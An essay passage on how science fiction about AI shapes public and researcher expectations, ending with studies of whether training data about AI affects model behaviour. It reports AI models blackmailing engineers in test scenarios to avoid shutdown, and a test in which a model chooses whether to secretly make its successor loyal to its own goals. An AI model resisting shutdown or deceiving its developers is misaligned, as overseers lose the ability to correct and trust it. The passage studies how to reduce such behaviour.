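The lack of stories about measuring AI matters especially for takeoff. Screen characters usually discover what a machine can do when it attacks them, whereas METR and other evaluators try to find out beforehand. Noessel found this gap puzzling because police and courtroom dramas are full of people checking on other people. He suggested that a writer would have to explain both the AI and the monitor, which would slow the story down. He also found far more human-level AI than superintelligence on screen. In *Untold AI*, he doubted that films had ever shown a proper superintelligence, because the characters keep outthinking it.

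Noessel made all these judgments himself and called the work "much more of a craft than a science". For example, he listed building superintelligences that balance one another as a missing demand, even though one of his 35 lessons is that multiple AIs balance each other. Perhaps he meant that nobody on screen builds them for that purpose, but another coder could easily have counted it as a match.

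The sample is also mostly American. According to *Untold AI*, companies in the United States helped make 103 of the 120 titles, while India, which produces far more films, contributed to only four. Noessel suspected that his English-language sources had missed some. A demand can also be missing on screen but common in other fiction. Upheaval in the labor market, for instance, is central to Čapek's *R.U.R.*

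### AI as a metaphor

Noessel treated each story as if it offered advice about AI. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, argues that science fiction is better understood as drama about people. Writers often start with a drama and invent the AI it requires, which helps explain why fictional AI so often has a human face, a will of its own or unlimited power.

On this reading, robots who want acceptance represent people whom society mistreats, and the replicants of *Blade Runner* show what ruthless capitalism does to workers. Skynet and Colossus represent the helplessness people feel before huge institutions, and they echo real dictatorships. Hermann also quotes an interpretation of HAL as representing an organization that can't admit its flaws and blames human error instead.

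Some details that are absurd if taken literally make sense as metaphors. The human power supply in *The Matrix*, for example, is a reasonable picture of people whose work sustains a system they can't see and never chose.

Hermann also argues that literal readings distract people from the real risks of AI, such as surveillance, discrimination and manipulation by companies and governments. That would follow if worrying about one danger made people less concerned about another, but it could also make them more concerned. Someone may first become suspicious of automated decisions after watching a film about Skynet.

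Part of the case is now out of date. Hermann quotes a House of Lords committee, which complained in 2018 that popular culture led people to imagine AI as a humanoid robot or "a highly intelligent, disembodied voice" that could help with all sorts of tasks. The committee said this didn't reflect what AI could do, but eight years later, AI voice assistants that help with many kinds of tasks are ordinary products.

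A story can also be both symbolic and literal. *Colossus* may express a fear of dictators and still raise the question of what happens when a government gives a machine control of its missiles. Vinge certainly meant the Singularity literally.

### Whether it matters where the idea came from

Political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi object to how literally people have taken Vinge. Their *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, begins by claiming that debates about AI "grow out of 1990s science fiction". They admire the novels but consider it a scandal that the Singularity still shapes the debate. They point out that the myth is at least twenty years older than the large language models (LLMs) that now seem to fulfill it. In *Vico's Singularity*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell traces both sides of Silicon Valley's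 argument to Vinge's 1993 essay. One side expects uncontrollable AI to crush humanity, and the other expects AI-enhanced humans to spread through the universe.

This starts the history too late, because Butler and Good had the main ideas long before Vinge. Vinge's main contributions were a memorable name and a larger audience.

Even if the idea of superintelligence had come entirely from novels, that wouldn't make it false. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. His bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once, but he was right that a weapon could use nuclear energy. Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt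 about building a real atomic bomb. Roosevelt would have made a serious mistake if he had dismissed their letter because he had already seen the idea in a novel.

Wells's bomb shows that an idea's appearance in fiction is no reason to disbelieve it, though it isn't a reason to believe it either. People remember the bomb because Wells turned out to be right, and they mostly forget the fictional weapons that would never work.

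Where people got an idea affects how much their agreement should impress us. A hundred engineers' shared expectation of a Singularity means a good deal if each reached that conclusion from different evidence. But if they all got the idea from *A Fire Upon the Deep* as teenagers, their agreement is closer to one opinion than a hundred.

Farrell and Shalizi also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. They describe LLMs as a social technology, comparable to a library, a market or a bureaucracy, because LLMs summarize what huge numbers of people have written and make it usable. They think it is a mistake to see LLMs as self-motivated agents in the making. If they are right, most fiction about superintelligence is about the wrong kind of thing. But in tests, some LLMs have done something like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, which is unlike anything a library does.

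### Researchers and founders

There are many accounts of fiction influencing people who work on AI, but nearly all are anecdotes. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, hoping to bring about the Singularity, which Vinge had made famous. Farrell and Shalizi say that many of the people who created and funded generative AI believed in the Singularity and built their business strategies around it. The heads of several AI companies have praised Banks's Culture novels.

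These accounts are good evidence of what people read and admired, but they don't show what those people would have done without the books. A founder who wanted to cure diseases or get rich might have started the same company without reading any fiction, and then quoted Banks because audiences enjoy it. Finding out whether the fiction made a difference would take an experiment that randomly assigned what future founders read, which nobody can run.

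AI researchers have also influenced fiction. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) describes Kubrick as "seduced by a narrative spun by AI scientists" when he made *2001*. Kubrick's advisers included Minsky and Good, so a researcher who says HAL inspired them may be repeating an older researcher's forecast without knowing it.

### Public expectations

*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* (Hermann, 2020) reports that in a 2019 survey by the German Informatics Society, 76 percent of respondents recognized the Terminator, more than any other AI in science fiction. But people can recognize a character without expecting anything like it in reality, so this result doesn't show that the stories influenced what they expect from AI.

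Researchers could test whether a film changes people's views of AI by questioning the same people before and after they watch it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers wouldn't settle the question, because people who already fear AI may choose to watch frightening films about it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a before-and-after design to study whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material about either LLMs or recommendation systems, and then answered again. The packets imitated online material such as news features and white papers, not fiction, but researchers could replace them with a film and ask again a few months later to see whether any effect had lasted.

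### AI models trained on stories about AI

The best experiments concern AI models, because researchers can control what a model learns from, which they can't do with people. LLMs learn from enormous amounts of text, including novels, film summaries and arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. If much of that text describes machines that lie and seize power, a model playing the part of an AI assistant might imitate them.

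Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small LLM on text that differed in what it contained about AI. They then gave each version thousands of imaginary situations with a choice between two actions. In one, which they adapted from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Two of the versions had extra documents in their training text, which made up about 1 percent of the total and described situations like those in some of the questions. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action:

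| Training text | Questions that the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 31 percent is fairly good evidence that writing about AI affects how models choose. The rise from 45 to 51 percent is much less convincing, because a model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, and because the extra documents about bad AI made no difference on the other questions. Documents about good AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions they didn't cover.

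The differences partly survived further training in helpfulness and safety. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version with good examples. The version with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away.

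The experiment tested the effect of fiction and nonfiction together. The filter removed factual discussion of AI as well as passages about characters like HAL, and the extra documents ranged from research papers to film plots. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested stories more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*. In an earlier study, AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude treated such scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories usually do. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

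Researchers used a model to write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail, training on them made bad behavior significantly less common than in a version trained without them. Training on a larger collection of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

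The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) makes the cause sound more certain than it is. Kutasov and colleagues wrote only that the model "most likely" got its expectations from science fiction. The success of the new stories doesn't prove that old ones caused the problem, because other remedies worked too. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced the bad behavior to about zero, with much less text. To test the cause, researchers would have to remove only science fiction from the training text.

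By Yudkowsky's argument, a story about a hostile machine isn't evidence that real machines will be hostile. But if stories do shape models, it could make them slightly more hostile, much as a false rumor that a bank is failing can start a run on it. This isn't a good reason for novelists to stop writing such stories. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good behavior worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. A developer could therefore keep *2001* in the training text and add stories in which the AI behaves well.
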